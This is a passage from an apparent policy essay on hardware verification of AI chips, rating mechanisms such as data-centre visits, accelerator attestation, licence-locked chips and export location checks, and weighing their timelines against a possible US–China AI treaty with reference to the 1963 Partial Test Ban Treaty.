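| Inspect a sample | Visits to data centres | Currently deployable |
| Collect signed verdicts | Attestation of workloads by TEEs on accelerators, to the standard governance needs | Requires R&D |
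| Respond | Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Respond | Chips that stop working without a renewed licence | Requires R&D |
| Respond | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

An export rule about location can use the mechanisms with better ratings, while a treaty on training runs needs several with worse ratings. Ansari considers this mismatch the main finding. Visits to data centres may deserve a lower rating when the owner is a hostile state. Ansari cites work by Brundage and colleagues which found that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

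FlexHEG will almost certainly miss its goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, since Ansari's rating implies that no working prototype was publicly documented by April 2026. If a retrofit takes two to four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimated, a project starting in December 2026 would have its first devices ready between late 2028 and late 2030. OpenTitan chips are already in production, and Amodo has hashed live traffic on a fast link, but engineers still have to combine parts like these into a device that works reliably inside a data centre and resists attack. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

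Time seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. IFP's proposed $30 million programme would cost 0.6 per cent as much as the $5 billion example site. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI security institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the US military's research agency, could fund the work. They also want pilot programmes with willing companies, and teams that try to break the devices before any state relies on them.

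Simpler checks could arrive sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of measures governments could introduce in about a year. If the final Chip Security Act keeps its one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have to require some form of check by the end of 2027, the year flexHEG was meant to be ready. That may be the first widespread check on AI chips, but it will probably check only the chips' location.

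### Preparing for a treaty that may never come

Proposals to slow AI development differ in how much they rely on verification. Plan A depends on it from the start. IFP's recommendation is more modest, because a government could pay for the hardware now without knowing whether any rival would agree to use it.

There are good reasons to doubt that a rival would. Baker and colleagues note that lawmakers in both the United States and China have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Friedman's criticism of Plan A, that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement, applies to every proposal of this kind. Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that arms control would be rare even if the two governments were on better terms.

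Someone who expects no treaty could still support part of the work. Export regulators would use a register, location checks and better-protected keys, and cloud customers would benefit from stronger attestation. An expensive enclosure that can withstand a government's attacks, or a checker with three processors from different makers, is harder to justify if no rival will ever rely on it.

One argument for building checkers anyway is that governments can change their minds faster than engineers can finish a chip. Baker and colleagues give the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as an example of a shock that led rivals to cooperate. Less than ten months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests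 because the parties could not agree on inspections, and the superpowers went on testing underground for nearly three decades. An AI treaty negotiated as quickly in 2027 could limit the number of chips at declared sites, because inspectors can count them, but a cap on training runs would probably have to wait until a checker was ready.
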